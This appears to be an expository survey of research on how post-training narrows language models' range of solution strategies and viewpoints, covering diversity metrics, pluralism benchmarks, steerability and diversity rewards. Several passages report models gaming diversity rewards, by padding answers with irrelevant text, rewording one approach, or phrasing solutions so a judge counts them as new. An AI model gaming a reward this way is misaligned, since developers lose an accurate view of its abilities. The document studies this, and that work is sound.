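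Several models found some of the same new strategies, so the last column amounts to 50 different ones. One came from a problem that asks for the chance of reaching 4 on a number line, starting at zero and moving one step up or down after each of eight coin tosses. The human solutions on the list count the successful paths in various ways. Gemini used the reflection principle. If a path reaches 4 but ends below it, flipping every step after the first visit to 4 gives a path that ends above it. There are equally many paths of each kind, so the total is the 28 paths that end at 4 plus twice the 9 that end above it, which makes 46 of 256 paths, or 23/128. The reflection principle is standard in probability textbooks, so the example is better evidence of gaps in the human list than of invention by the model.

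Yang and colleagues repeated the request twice for 20 of the problems, which had 55 human strategies in total. Gemini's coverage rose from 35 strategies to 37 and then 39, or 71%. DeepSeek's rose from 28 to 36 and then 38, so its first run had missed at least 10 strategies that it could produce. Three runs are too few to show that a model lacks a particular strategy, because by the sampling formula given earlier, a strategy absent from all three could still appear in up to 63% of runs.

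### A community compared with one model

These results don't show that the models are less flexible than a single person, because the human list pools the work of many solvers who had years to add alternatives, while each model had one attempt in the main test. Gemini's average of 2.3 strategies per problem may well exceed what one strong student would offer. A fairer test would give individual people the same request, or compare the pooled human list with many runs of a model.

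The study also does not directly measure the effect of preference tuning, because it includes no base model or intermediate checkpoints. The missing strategies might have been rare before post-training, or SFT might have removed them. The models may also have seen published solutions to these problems in training, which would raise their coverage. The labels also introduce error. Two language models assigned the families, and people settled disagreements. When people checked a sample on which the two models had agreed, they chose the same family 85% of the time.

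In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid the pooling problem by pairing one human solution with one model solution for each of 4,895 problems. They labelled the solutions using a list of 30 general strategies. People relied more on symmetry and on adding lines to a diagram, while the model relied more on coordinates and algebra. The difference was greatest in geometry, where the models in the other study also missed the largest number of human strategies. In number theory, the human and model solutions used similar strategies, although Yang and colleagues found a large gap there. These findings are compatible because a model's usual method can resemble a person's even if the model offers fewer alternatives.

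A strategy that a model seldom chooses may still be available on request. Liang and colleagues gave two small models one strategy at a time as a hint and found that a strategy's frequency in solutions didn't predict how much it helped. Some structural strategies that were less common in model solutions, such as using similar triangles, worked well as hints when they came from human solutions. But the researchers scored only the final answer, so a model could have solved the problem its usual way without using the hint. Establishing steerable range would also require checking that the solution used the requested method.

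## Viewpoints by default and on instruction

A model that seldom expresses a viewpoint by default may still express it when asked, just as it may produce an unusual method of proof on request. An auditor therefore has to measure both the model's default range and the range it can produce on instruction. Diversity scores normally cover only the default range, and can measure even that inaccurately.

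### Many wordings of one view, many views in one answer

Sixteen differently worded arguments for the same side can score as highly varied, as the compulsory-voting example showed. Grouping answers by meaning helps only partly. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulations with language models, points out that high semantic entropy signals uncertainty on a factual question but would reflect several reasonable viewpoints on an open-ended one. The open-ended case holds only if each group is a different viewpoint, not just another reason for the same side. Contradiction scores don't solve the problem, since on value-laden prompts they couldn't distinguish opposed stances from incoherence.

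A diversity score can also fall when answers become more balanced. Suppose a base model answers "Should voting be compulsory?" sixteen times, with eight short arguments for and eight against. After tuning, it gives the same long answer all sixteen times, one that sets out both sides, so a reader who asks once now sees both sides instead of one. If we label each answer "for", "against" or "both", the stance entropy falls from 0.693 to zero. The embedding distance between answers also falls to zero.

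*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) names the properties involved. A model has Overton pluralism if it outputs the whole spectrum of reasonable answers. (The "Overton window" is the set of opinions considered reasonable in public debate.) It has distributional pluralism if its answers over many samples match the distribution of views in some population. It has steerable pluralism if a user can direct it to reflect a particular perspective, which is steerable range for viewpoints. In the example, tuning traded distributional pluralism for Overton pluralism. This helps someone who asks the question once but hurts a social scientist who draws a thousand answers to stand in for a thousand voters.

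### Models as survey respondents

Opinion polls offer a human reference for viewpoints, because pollsters record how many people chose each answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they read off the probability that the model gave to each option. With $N$ options in order, from "A great deal" to "Not at all", for instance, they scored the match between the model's distribution $D_m$ and people's distribution $D_h$ as

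$$1-\frac{W(D_m,D_h)}{N-1}.$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, tuned with RLHF, typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, such as an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden. Its answers matched the most common views of liberals and moderates, but not the spread of opinion within those groups. Its match with liberals was 0.721, compared with 0.774 for the older base model davinci. With very conservative respondents, text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and davinci scored 0.772.

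The match score alone wouldn't have exposed the concentration. If people split 80:20 on a two-option question, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.8, while a model that answers 50:50 scores 0.7. Santurkar and colleagues found the problem by looking at the distributions.

They also tested steering by telling the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups. They tried three ways of giving this instruction and kept whichever worked best on each question. Steering moved most models somewhat closer to the group's views, but models that had matched some groups better than others generally still did.

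These models are now several generations old, and OpenAI disclosed too little about their training for the comparison to isolate the effect of preference tuning. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models. The questions were also multiple choice, so the answers don't show whether the same model would take one side in an essay.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether simulated people differ from each other as real people do. One of their tasks comes from a psychology experiment where participants chose the colour they associated with a word such as "chalk", and later chose again. If two people's colours are no further apart than one person's two choices, the group may share a single set of associations. The diversity measure is the gap between these two kinds of variation, divided by $\sqrt2$. For people it averaged 15.82, which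 corresponds to a gap of about 22 units of perceived colour difference.

They then simulated 150 people with each of ten small models, either by raising the temperature or by adding text to the prompt, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job. No model came close to 15.82. Preference-tuned models usually scored no higher than their untuned counterparts, except for the Gemma models when the temperature changed. The evidence on tuning comes from only three of the five planned pairs, because the researchers dropped two untuned models that gave too many invalid colours. Random or scrambled sentences in the prompt raised diversity more than descriptions of people did, which is a reason to doubt that the added variety represented different people.

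A second task strengthens this doubt. Real and simulated participants judged, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and a clustering model estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. It was very low for most models, and most showed no rise for politicians. But a score based on disagreement would have rated the models as no less varied than people, because two real participants picked at random agreed on half of the judgments and two simulated ones agreed about as often or less. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the models' variation didn't correspond to structured differences in concepts. The simulated participants mostly varied without forming the distinct groups found among real participants.

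### How many views does an answer cover?

Newer benchmarks count the views that an answer includes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the count as two fractions. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people hold or regard as defensible, and $O_M$ is the set that the model expresses, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

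Suppose people hold five views on a question. A base model that expresses all five, along with five that nobody would defend, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5. A tuned model that expresses four of the five and nothing else has a coverage of 0.8 and a validity of 1. Coverage fell because the tuned model lost a view that people hold, and validity rose because it dropped the views nobody would defend, but a diversity score doesn't separate these two changes.

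*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertonBench, the largest human study of coverage, built from 60 questions and a representative sample of 1,208 Americans. Each participant took three questions and, for each, wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the answer is at least 4 out of 5.

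On average, the models covered 39% of the viewpoints. DeepSeek V3 covered the most, at 41%. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 17%, which implies that a typical question has about six viewpoints and that the models covered between two and three of them on average. The eight models together covered 69% of the viewpoints, so many of the views missing from one model's answer appear in another's.

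Coverage scores depend on how viewpoints are weighted. On gun control, participants fell into six groups. An answer that represented only the largest group, with 61% of participants, and a group with 5% would cover 33% of the viewpoints but about 66% of the people. Across all questions, the models' average rises to 48% when each viewpoint is weighted by its number of supporters, which is still less than the 52% that an answer would get by covering only the largest group every time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be too mixed to reach the threshold. About 60 people answered each question, so whether a model covered the view of a group with 5% of them depends on only three people's ratings.

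They also compared coverage with political neutrality, using another study's ratings of perceived slant. The seven models that appeared in both studies all leaned Democratic, and those with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was $-0.41$). With seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Still, the two properties differ in principle, because a bland centrist answer can look neutral and leave out every minority view.

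Coverage doesn't measure how often each viewpoint appears. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) grouped sentences from human reviews of 100 books into recurring points, then checked which of those points appeared in reviews by five models. Some combinations of model and prompt came close to covering the full spectrum, but the rarer points were still disproportionately scarce. A point that falls from 10% of reviews to 1% still counts as covered, although a drop that large would fail any reasonable version of the certificate condition. Majer and colleagues therefore also compare how the points are distributed in human and model reviews, and they criticise single scores such as the Vendi Score because they don't show which perspectives are absent.

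Coverage can also depend on whether the prompt reveals the user's own belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer includes. Answers included fewer claims when the prompt revealed the user's belief, a loss that would not show up in a score from neutral prompts.

Most of these methods need a judge to decide whether a text contains a view, and human raters are expensive. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) notes that the study of online discussions leaves this decision to a language model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings well enough to rank the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.88). But *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of arguments from the debate site Kialo and from Reddit,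 reports that language models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. For example, "Compulsory voting does raise turnout, but abstaining is a right" takes one side, but a model that misreads the concession could count two viewpoints.

These benchmarks measure how far tuned models fall short of people. The shortfall may have causes other than preference tuning, and none of the benchmarks compares the same model before and after that tuning.

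### Did the longer answers absorb the missing ones?

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compare a base model with its tuned version and argue that the apparent loss of diversity is largely harmless. Their main comparison is between Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, both with seven billion parameters. They use 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each.

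The tuned model's answers to the contested questions were about twice as similar to each other in word overlap as the base model's (0.36 against 0.17), and much longer (412 words against 37). GPT-4 labelled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no". The tuned model's answers were "both" far more often and received the same label more consistently, as in the example of the sixteen balanced answers.

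For the open-ended questions, the researchers had GPT-4 judge how helpful each of the base model's answers was and how much of it also appeared in the tuned model's answer. When the tuned model left out much of a base model's answer, that answer tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that tuning removes poor material and combines the rest into one longer answer.

This is good evidence that a fall in diversity between samples can be a false alarm. It is weaker evidence that no view disappeared, partly because the sampling would have left many minority views out of the comparison. Five answers have only a 10% chance of including a view that the base model expresses 2% of the time. The temperature of 0.5 makes rare views even rarer. In the earlier yes-or-no example, it would cut "No" from 20% to 6%.

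The labels are also coarse. "Both" means that an answer presents two sides of a yes-or-no question, but participants in OvertonBench fell into about six groups on a typical question. An answer on gun control that weighs regulation against the right to bear arms would count as "both" and could still leave four of the six groups unrepresented. A judge that rates helpfulness may also mark down an unpopular view because a base model expressed it clumsily, and losing that view would then look like removing a poor answer.

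Lake and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including their use of small models and of GPT-4 as judge. They found no sign that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but warn against taking this as evidence that models will handle diverse views properly in high-stakes settings.

Their other main result is that the base model could already write like the tuned one. When they gave the base model worked examples and a summary of the tuned model's answer, its closest attempt resembled that answer almost as much as the tuned model's own answers resembled each other (0.33 against 0.34 on the open-ended questions). They didn't test the reverse, whether the tuned model could still write everything the base model could, which is the question that matters for lost range.

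### Training a model towards one side

*POW* (2025) compared the political positions that released models take by default with the positions they will argue for when asked. Most leaned left and liberal by default. Most were also "unwilling or unable" to argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that combine free-market economics with social liberalism. That phrase doesn't distinguish unwillingness from inability. The area of political opinion that Meta's Llama models would argue for grew from version 2 to version 4, so the restriction isn't a fixed result of post-training.

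Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models to favour one side, in order to separate the views a model expresses by default from those it can express when instructed. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions. The questions cover six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, such as individualism against collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the two actions represent opposite ends of the uncertainty avoidance dimension.

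For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which makes twelve runs. Training used 1,417 questions. Testing used the other 1,536, including every question about work or family, two topics that they left out of training altogether. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. At each checkpoint they ran three tests:

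- **Default:** the model gets the question without any mention of a perspective.
- **Steering:** the prompt describes one pole and tells the model to answer accordingly. A question passes only if the model follows the instruction for each pole.
- **Recognition:** the prompt describes one pole and asks which action matches it. Again, the model must be right for both poles.

They showed the model the two actions in both orders and averaged the results. They also removed the options and had the model answer in its own words, and a language model rated the stance from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1. The free-form scores are oriented so that 7 means full agreement with the trained pole (default) or with the instruction (steering), and 4 is neutral. The last column is for a repair described below.

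| Test | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: chooses the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steering: follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition: matches both descriptions | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Training cut the share of questions on which the model could take either side on request from nearly 90% to under 1%. On the questions where it failed, it chose the side it had been trained to choose, whichever side the prompt asked for. On new topics, work and family, the final models chose the trained side 99% of the time and could take either side on request on only about 1% of questions, so they had learned a general preference rather than a list of answers.

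Free-form answers remained steerable for longer than multiple-choice answers. After 48 training steps, the model passed the multiple-choice steering test on only 27% of questions, but when told to argue for the opposing side in its own words, it still scored 5.94, down from 6.28. After 1,314 steps, the multiple-choice figure was 0.7% and the free-form score was 4.89, still slightly on the requested side. GPT-4.1 mini showed the same pattern, and its free-form steering declined only at the last two checkpoints. Multiple choice therefore exaggerates how much a user would notice. A user who asked one of these models for an essay on the opposing side would usually have got one that leaned that way, but more weakly than before.

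### Weaker signals and stronger penalties

RLHF and DPO produced the same two effects, and their size depended on the KL penalty. (The paper labels its runs by the inverse of the penalty, converted here to the strength $\beta$ used earlier.) With RLHF at $\beta=0.2$, the models chose the trained pole 52% of the time, about where they started. At 0.02 and below, they chose it between 86% and 96% of the time. Steering and recognition declined over training at every penalty strength, and faster when the penalty was weak. These multiple-choice figures need some caution. The test compares two answer letters, but the final RLHF models gave those letters less than half of their probability on average, and only 13% at $\beta=0.1$, so they might not have chosen either one.

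People rarely all agree on such questions, so Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on data in which a quarter of the labels favoured the other pole. At the weakest penalty, the resulting models chose the trained pole 93% of the time, about the same as the 92% for unanimous labels. When 45% of the labels dissented, the models chose it 70% of the time. Dierking and colleagues link this drop to smaller reward gaps, but by the reward-gap calculation given earlier, even a gap of 0.01 should determine which pole a model chooses at that penalty. A simpler explanation, consistent with their published figures, is that the reward models trained with 45% dissent scored the trained pole higher on only about two thirds of the held-out questions, and the tuned models seem to have followed them.

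### Lost ability or lost access?

Steering might fail because the model can't tell which action fits the requested view, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues found that failures of recognition and steering mostly occurred together. Steering rarely worked when the model couldn't match an action to its description. On a smaller set of questions, the model passed the recognition test but steering still failed.

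The trained model matched both descriptions on only 11% of the questions, while random guessing would match both on 25%. A score below chance doesn't mean the model had forgotten what collectivism is. It was probably naming the trained action whatever the prompt asked, in which case the same habit also caused the failed recognition.

The repair supports this reading. Starting from the collapsed Llama-3.1 models, the researchers trained only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both poles. After a small number of steps, recognition and steering both recovered from near zero to over 90%, and free-form steering ended above its original level. The default mostly stayed as the first round of training had set it. In ten of the twelve runs, the model still chose the trained pole at least 92% of the time, though in one run this fell to 35%. The quick recovery suggests that the ability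 was more likely inaccessible than erased. But the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so some of the recovery may only come from practice on a closely related task.

A smaller experiment on political survey questions complicates the link between recognition and steering. The two poles were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before any training, Llama-3.1 gave the liberal position on 82% of questions and passed the recognition test on only 13%. One-sided SFT lowered steering from 46% to 31%, as expected, but it also raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steering to 66%, so the repair worked here too, even though a loss of recognition can't have caused the drop in steering.

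Dierking and colleagues also tried to protect the model's default mix of stances by adding a penalty that grows as the mix departs from a target the developer chooses. In two preliminary runs, the mix moved closer to its target while the model still learned the rewarded behaviour on another dimension. The method pools stances over all relevant prompts, and they note that a model could therefore meet the target by taking only one side of each question, as long as the side varied across questions. An audit that pools stance counts over prompts has the same weakness.

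### Why default samples can't settle it

A narrow default can be a deliberate choice. A cooking assistant may suggest recipes with meat until a user says she is vegan, and this is fine if it then changes its suggestions. An assistant that keeps suggesting chicken has lost range that she needs, but the two assistants give the same recipes to someone who mentions no diet.

A model's default answers to a question $x$ come from the distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$, and its answers under an instruction $c$ come from $\pi(y\mid x,c)$. Two models can have the same default distribution but completely different distributions under $c$. Any metric computed from default samples then has the same expected value for both models. More samples make the estimate of $\pi(y\mid x)$ more precise, and a better embedding or judge describes those samples more accurately, but neither provides information about the answers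 under $c$.

The DPO runs come close to a real case. GPT-4.1 mini's default answers collapsed almost completely at every penalty strength, but steering stayed above 80% at $\beta=2$ and fell below 25% at $\beta=0.05$. A developer who looked only at default answers would have judged these two models equally narrow, although the $\beta=2$ model could still take the other side on request and the $\beta=0.05$ model mostly couldn't.

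A default that has barely moved also doesn't guarantee that instructions still work. In free-form answers, the RLHF models with the strongest penalties kept the most balanced defaults, scoring 4.42 at $\beta=0.2$ against 6.16 at $\beta=0.001$. But the strongly penalised models were among the hardest to steer, scoring 4.31 at $\beta=0.1$ against 5.38 at $\beta=0.001$. The exact gap in steering scores is uncertain because the judge rejected about a third of the answers at each of those two settings as malformed.

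If a view appears in a model's default samples, the model can still write it, though perhaps not reliably on request. Finding out whether the model can write a view that never appears there requires instructing it to do so.

### A stress test

One-sided training is a stress test, and Dierking and colleagues state that their setup doesn't characterise deployed models. Developers usually train on many objectives, and few would reward the same pole of a cultural value on every question. Each configuration was also run only once, so the variation across random seeds is unknown. The experiments show that standard methods can remove steerable range along with default range when the training signal consistently favours one side, and that a slight majority among raters may be enough to shift the default. How much range a particular product has lost would have to be measured separately. Dierking and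 colleagues cite earlier work in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks, but those comparisons don't show which part of post-training was responsible.

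## Experiments that train a model to keep its diversity score high

Some training methods include a diversity score in the reward, so a model gets a higher reward when its answers differ from one another. A developer who uses such a method can cite a consistently high score during training as evidence that the model kept its range. But this training tests a metric more severely than checking it on answers written by people or by an ordinary model, because those answers weren't produced to exploit its flaws. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the reward, and rewording an old solution can raise a distance score as much as finding a new one.

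Suppose a model solves a math problem by approach A 90% of the time and by approach B 10% of the time. The average textual distance is 0.60 between two solutions with the same approach and 0.70 between two with different approaches. Two random solutions share an approach 82% of the time, so the overall average is 0.618. Using both approaches equally often would raise it to 0.65. The model could also reach 0.65 by dropping B and varying the wording of A until its solutions average that far apart, and a model can usually vary its wording more easily than its mathematical approach.

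### Two kinds of diversity reward

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, show that the results of training for diversity depend heavily on the formula used to measure it. They trained a model to recommend a city to visit and drew 100 recommendations. With an ordinary reward, the model kept naming the same city. When they added mean pairwise embedding distance to the reward, two cities dominated, because average distance rewards clustering at a few extremes.

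Their own method, DQO, rewards the determinant of the similarity matrix instead. For vectors of length one, this is the squared volume that the answers' vectors span, and it is zero if any two vectors are identical. If four answers form two pairs, with identical vectors within each pair and right angles between the pairs, their mean distance is 0.67 and their determinant is 0. Four answers that all have a cosine of 1/3 with each other have the same mean distance, but a determinant of 0.59. In training, DQO adds one to each diagonal entry and takes the logarithm of the determinant, which keeps the reward finite. DQO produced the most varied set of cities.

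The determinant improves the formula, but which answers count as different still depends on the embedding. On mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for correctness and diversity answered correctly and then added irrelevant text, which changed the response's embedding. They replaced the correctness check with a reward model that scores the whole response, and report that the padding didn't occur.

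*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVER, a training method that gives a diversity bonus only to correct solutions. One version measures textual diversity, which is one minus a solution's average BLEU overlap with the other solutions to the same problem. The other measures equation diversity, which is the share of a solution's formulas that appear in none of the other solutions. Hu and colleagues report better accuracy than with ordinary training, including a gain of 6.7 percentage points in the share of problems from a 2025 competition solved within 32 attempts.

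The paper also presents a proof that the bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal. The standard version of this theorem requires the bonus to cancel out by the last step in tasks that end, such as writing a solution. The paper's derivation leaves the diversity of the finished solution in the reward, so the more unusual of two correct solutions earns more reward. The bonus therefore influences which correct solutions the model learns to write, and its effect on the model's range depends on what counts as unusual.

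### Did two solutions use the same approach?

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested both methods in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026). They count two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Differences in wording, notation and layout don't count. They didn't count for the 217 families of human solutions either, but here models wrote all the solutions.

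To get a human reference, they collected 80 pairs of solutions, four for each of 20 problems from the MATH dataset of competition questions. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled the pairs, with two annotators for each pair. The two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs. Since about half the pairs had been chosen to share an approach, guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so whether two solutions share an approach is less clear in some subjects than in others.

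The researchers settled the disputed pairs themselves and compared the final labels with those of an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The judge matched 85% of the labels overall. It matched 62 of the 64 on which the annotators had agreed, which leaves only 6 of the 16 they had disputed. The judge is therefore a good substitute for people on clear pairs, but it does no better than chance on disputed ones.

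Lee and colleagues then looked for problems that allow several approaches. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each problem, a small model tried each one, and the judge checked that the successful ones were distinct. About a third of the MATH training problems passed this filter with at least three distinct approaches that worked. Only 9 of 1,319 GSM8K problems did, partly because the filter also excluded problems with short solutions. Correct GSM8K solutions had become more alike during Olmo 3's post-training. If GSM8K problems rarely allow different approaches, much of that narrowing may have been in wording.

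### Telling two approaches from three

Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the same conditions and present the answer in the same format. The median overlap between solutions was 61%. Bigram distance (based on two-word sequences) and embedding distance were both worse at telling approaches apart on problems with more overlap. Light rewording, such as writing $y=mx+b$ as $mx-y+b=0$, was also enough to put solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. Equation diversity would also count that change as a new formula.

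For a larger test, the researchers built sets of four solutions and checked how often each metric gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. They tried word-sequence distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of unique equations, and a measure that compares solutions step by step. All of them did well when comparing a set with one approach to a set with two, but their accuracy dropped substantially for two against three and for three against four.

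Part of this drop follows from averaging. A set of four solutions contains six pairs. Going from one approach to two, each used twice, makes four of those pairs differ in approach. Going from two to three, or from three to four, makes only one more pair differ. A metric based on average distance therefore has about a quarter as much signal for the later steps as for the first, even if it measures each pair equally well. This is still a real weakness, and it matters most to a developer whose model starts with several approaches and loses one.

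In a comparison of single pairs, embedding distance was the weakest of the three metrics tested, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of the three models. But embeddings had clearly outperformed word counts in Tevet and Berant's test on short replies and story endings. So a metric that works for everyday replies may be a poor choice for solution methods.

### What happened to the approaches in training

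For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with three and seven billion parameters on the MATH problems for 100 steps. Ordinary RLVR with the GRPO algorithm served as the comparison for DQO and the two versions of DIVER. The researchers then drew 64 solutions to each of 150 problems and had the judge sort the correct ones by approach. From these groups they estimated how many approaches a random selection of 16 correct solutions would contain. If approach $i$ accounts for $n_i$ of $M$ correct solutions, the estimate is

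$$\sum_i\left[1-\binom{M-n_i}{16}\Big/\binom{M}{16}\right],$$

where each term is the probability that the selection includes approach $i$. If 60 of 64 solutions use one approach and 4 use another, the estimate is 1.69, and an even split gives 2.00. A fall can therefore mean that an approach became rarer rather than that it disappeared.

The table gives accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems, along with the estimated number of approaches. For the smaller model, the researchers repeated the count with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as judge.

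| Training | Accuracy, one attempt (3B) | Solved within 32 attempts (3B) | Approaches, GPT-5.2 (3B) | Approaches, Claude (3B) | Approaches, GPT-5.2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.85 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, textual | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.57 |

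Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model, no matter which judge counted them. DIVER kept its textual and equation diversity scores high during training, so anyone relying on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the model had kept its range.

The ranking of the trained models is much less certain. On the 3B model, DQO and the equation reward scored slightly above ordinary RLVR, and the textual reward scored well below it, at 1.52 against 1.79. Claude scored all four within 0.08 of each other. When the researchers repeated the 3B training with three random seeds, the averages were 1.71 for ordinary RLVR, 1.69 for DQO, 1.61 for textual diversity and 1.75 for equation diversity, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.14. On the 7B model, all three diversity rewards scored below ordinary RLVR. The evidence supports the claim that these rewards failed to preserve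 the base model's approaches, but it doesn't establish that rewarding textual diversity makes the loss worse.

Longer training didn't reverse the decline. After 200 steps, ordinary RLVR and textual DIVER had both fallen to 1.45. DQO kept 1.59, but its accuracy was 25.9%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary RLVR, so it may have kept more approaches only because it learned less.

Lee and colleagues also broke down the rise in DIVER's textual diversity between steps 25 and 100. Let $\alpha$ be the share of pairs with the same approach, and let $\mu_{\text{same}}$ and $\mu_{\text{diff}}$ be the average textual distances within and between approaches. With bars for averages over the two checkpoints, the change in the score is

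$$\bar\alpha\,\Delta\mu_{\text{same}}+(1-\bar\alpha)\,\Delta\mu_{\text{diff}}+\Delta\alpha\,(\bar\mu_{\text{same}}-\bar\mu_{\text{diff}}).$$

The first term, more varied text within the same approach, made up 80.6% of the gain. This doesn't show that solutions with the same approach spread out more than others did, because if four pairs in five share an approach and rewording pushes every pair apart equally, the first term gets 80% of the gain automatically. The second term doesn't capture new approaches either. Only the third changes with the mix of approaches, so 80.6% may understate how much of the gain came from wording.

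Textual DIVER also solved more problems within 32 attempts than ordinary RLVR did, and it kept a lead of about one percentage point across the three seeds. Developers sometimes use success over many attempts as a sign of varied reasoning. In this experiment, that success rate rose above the base model's while the number of approaches fell, so it can't replace a count of approaches.

The lost approaches had practical value. In a separate experiment, the researchers told instruction-tuned models which approach to use, then took the majority answer among 16 solutions. With four approaches instead of one, accuracy rose from 58% to 65% for a small Qwen model and from 45% to 57% for a small Llama model. These models could evidently make some use of the approaches they were told to take. Giving the same instructions to the checkpoints trained with diversity rewards would help show whether they had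 lost steerable range or only default range.

### Using the judge as the reward

If textual scores reward the wrong kind of variety, one remedy is to reward the number of approaches directly. Lee and colleagues did this with a smaller open judge, Qwen3.5-35B, because GPT-5.2 would have cost too much to run throughout training. The judge grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and in the main version each solution in a group of $n$ earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$. For eight correct solutions, the bonuses total 2.83 if all eight are in one group, 4 if they are in two groups of four, and 8 if each is in its own group. The model can earn more by finding a new approach, or by writing the old one so that the judge puts it in a separate group.

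The results point to the second route. In the main version, the number of approaches fell from 2.03 in the base model to 1.66 by the training judge's count, a drop of 18%, and from 2.30 to 1.43 by GPT-5.2's count, a drop of 38%. Two other versions of the bonus ended at 1.49 and 1.50 by GPT-5.2's count, also below ordinary RLVR. The training judge scored both slightly above ordinary RLVR, so a developer who relied on it could have reported that the reward worked.

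While developing their judge's instructions, the researchers found that a simple prompt made it treat solutions as different because of notation, formatting or extra checking steps. They added rules against this, but training could still plausibly exploit the judge's errors on these features. The 38% figure is also uncertain, because the researchers checked GPT-5.2 against human labels of base models' solutions, which don't show how accurate it is on solutions written to earn this bonus. The experiment covered only the 3B model.

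Another experiment used fine-tuning instead of a diversity reward. The researchers trained one model on responses that each solved a problem using three approaches, and a second model on responses that presented one approach in three formats. When asked for three solutions to each olympiad problem, the first model got 68% of them right and the second 56%. To check the first model's behaviour, the researchers counted phrases such as "another approach". The count shows that the model announced new approaches more often, but not that it used more of them.

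### What carries over to preference tuning

All of Lee and colleagues' reward experiments use RLVR on small models, and none measures preference tuning. Range is harder to keep in preference tuning because acceptable answers can earn different rewards, whereas RLVR gives every correct solution the same basic reward. An example is the gap of 0.1 that turned an even split between two views into 88:12 at $\beta=0.05$. If the model can phrase both views in equally varied ways, a bonus for varied wording goes to both almost equally and leaves most of that gap in place.

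Slocum and colleagues address the gap without rewarding a diversity score. Instead of the KL penalty's single strength, their method, Soft Preference Learning, has two: $\alpha$ for the model's own entropy and $\beta$ for closeness to the reference model. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Keeping $\beta$ at 0.05 and raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 changes the 88:12 split to about 62:38. It also flattens the reference distribution. An answer that was 10,000 times less likely than another with the same reward becomes only ten times less likely, so the reward has to score nonsense reliably low.

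Another difference is that preference tuning gives the model less opportunity to exploit errors in the diversity score. In its usual offline form, DPO learns from pairs that developers select before training, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new text to be scored. Errors in the score still affect which pairs developers select. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) uses offline data in this way to train multi-step agents. It aims to keep several successful courses of action, so its axis of diversity is explicit, though limited to the successes in the data.

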